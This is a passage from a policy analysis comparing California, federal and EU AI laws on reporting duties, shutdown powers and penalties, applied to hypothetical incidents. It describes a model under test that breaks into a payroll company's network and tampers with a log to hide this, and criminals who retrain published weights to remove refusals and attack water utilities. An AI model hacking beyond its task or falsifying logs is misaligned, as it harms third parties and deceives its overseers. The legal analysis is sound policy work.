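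The bill's sponsor, Lieu, evidently wants it to cover such cases. He told CNBC in August 2026 that Congress should pass it that year because models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) on his office's website. A court would give the bill's text far more weight than a television interview.

The EU case is uncertain for a different reason. Under Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The developer is such a provider because it already sells other models there, but it is unclear whether it owes the Act's duties for a model it has never sold.

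Even if it does, the Commission's strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, would have no effect on a model that was never on the market. The Commission could ask for better safeguards, but only after an evaluation had raised serious concern about a systemic risk. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, requires the AI Office to consult the board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. These steps would take too long to stop a model that was still inside the payroll company's network.

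SB 53 is more relevant here than in the electricity case, but only because the model tampered with the log. The developer would have to report this deception if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking. If the model had broken into the same company without hiding anything, the developer would not have to report the break-in.

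If Congress passed H.R. 9917, a single report might eventually satisfy both laws. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to do this would violate California law if it then broke the federal rule.

Both deadlines are 15 days, but the federal bill doesn't require a 24-hour warning and has a broader exemption for tests. California would be unwise to accept it as a substitute, because a developer might then not have to tell either government about the payroll break-in.

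The payroll company could sue for negligence, whichever of the four laws applied. SB 1047 would also let the Attorney General claim damages if the developer had broken the bill's rules.

### Criminals use a published model

In 2027 the developer published the weights of another model, and it also sells hosted access to that model. Criminals download the weights, retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it on their own machines. In March 2028 they follow its precise instructions to disable the control systems of several water companies. The attack causes $600 million of damage but no deaths or injuries.

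No order to the developer could stop the criminals' copy. The water companies can disconnect their systems and the police can try to seize the machines, but they could do that without any of these laws. The laws differ mainly in what the developer had to do before publishing the model and what it might owe afterwards.

SB 1047 covers both most fully. The developer would have had to test for the effects of retraining and could not have published the weights if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The attack would probably count as a critical harm because the damage exceeds $500 million and the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. If the developer had ignored tests showing that a few hours of retraining removed every refusal, the Attorney General would have a strong case for penalties and damages.

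It is less clear whether the developer must report the attack. The bill requires reports of incidents affecting the covered model or any derivatives that the developer controls. The developer does not control the criminals' copy, so it could argue that the 72-hour deadline does not apply. The Attorney General could reply that the attack revealed a danger in the original model, which the developer still runs for its own customers. I think that reply would probably succeed.

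The $600 million of damage far exceeds the $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917, and the developer did not intend the attack. The developer could still argue that the conduct was the criminals', not the technology's, because people directed each step. If that argument failed, the developer would have to report the attack within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The Secretary could then order the developer to act, but few orders would help. Closing the hosted service would cut off law-abiding customers without stopping the criminals, which would be hard to defend as proportionate. The power to demand documents and testimony might be more useful, for example to find out how the criminals had removed the safeguards.

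The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, and the developer would have to take down the download page for European users. That might prevent some later attacks, although people who already had the weights could keep sharing them. The Code would require a first report within two days if the disruption to the water supply was serious and irreversible, or within 15 days if the attack only caused serious harm to property. Both periods would start when the developer learned that its model was involved, which might take weeks if the criminals had hidden the evidence.

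SB 53 would not require a report because the damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold and the model did not act without human oversight. The law excludes falls in the value of equity, so a further $700 million loss in the value of the water companies' shares would not count toward the threshold, even though it would bring the total above $1 billion.

SB 53 would still have required the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the weights, because the law's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. If the developer had knowingly played down the risk of cyberattacks, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million.

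### What the penalties punish

For this developer, the maximum penalties range from $1 million to $600 million:

| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Conduct punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fixed limit | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% × $200 million | $20 million | Breaking the bill's rules in a way that causes injury, death, property damage or theft, or imminently threatens public safety |
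| SB 1047, later violation | 30% × $200 million | $60 million | The same conduct again |
| H.R. 9917 | 10 days × $20 million | $200 million | Defying a federal shutdown order for ten days |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million | Intentionally or negligently breaking the rules for general-purpose models, including by withholding information or access or ignoring a request to withdraw a model |

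The EU figure is 600 times the California one, but a fine near the EU maximum would make sense only for something much worse than sending one report late, which might cost a developer $1 million in California. According to the European Commission's text, Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code of Practice.

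Comparing the same conduct gives a different picture. Suppose the developer runs its hosted model for ten days without any way to shut it down, and nothing goes wrong:

- Under H.R. 9917, it could owe 10 × $2 million = $20 million.
- Under SB 1047, it would probably owe no penalty unless the lack of a switch was itself an imminent threat to public safety, but a court could order it to build one.
- Under SB 53, it would owe nothing unless it had promised a shutdown capability in its framework.
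- Under the EU AI Act, the Commission would have to show that the missing switch was a failure to control systemic risk. The limit would then be $600 million.

H.R. 9917 is therefore the only one of the four that directly penalizes a developer for lacking a switch even when nothing has gone wrong.

The penalties also scale with different things. SB 1047's limits depend on the cost of computing, so if prices fell by a quarter, an identical new model would cost $150 million and the limits would drop to $15 million and $45 million, even if the model earned more. The EU's limit rises with the company's total turnover, including sales unrelated to AI. The federal penalty grows every day and would reach the EU's $600 million if the company refused to comply for 30 days.

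This developer takes in about $55 million a day, so SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals less than half an hour of revenue. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, but even $10 million would have been less than five hours of revenue. The penalty alone gives the developer little reason to comply, though it might still do so to protect its reputation.

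None of these penalties goes to the victims. If the developer had failed to take reasonable care, SB 1047 would let the Attorney General claim damages for the $600 million loss from the attack on the water companies, on top of a $20 million penalty. Under H.R. 9917, the developer would owe nothing if it had kept its switch, reported on time and obeyed every order, even if it had tested the model carelessly before publishing it.
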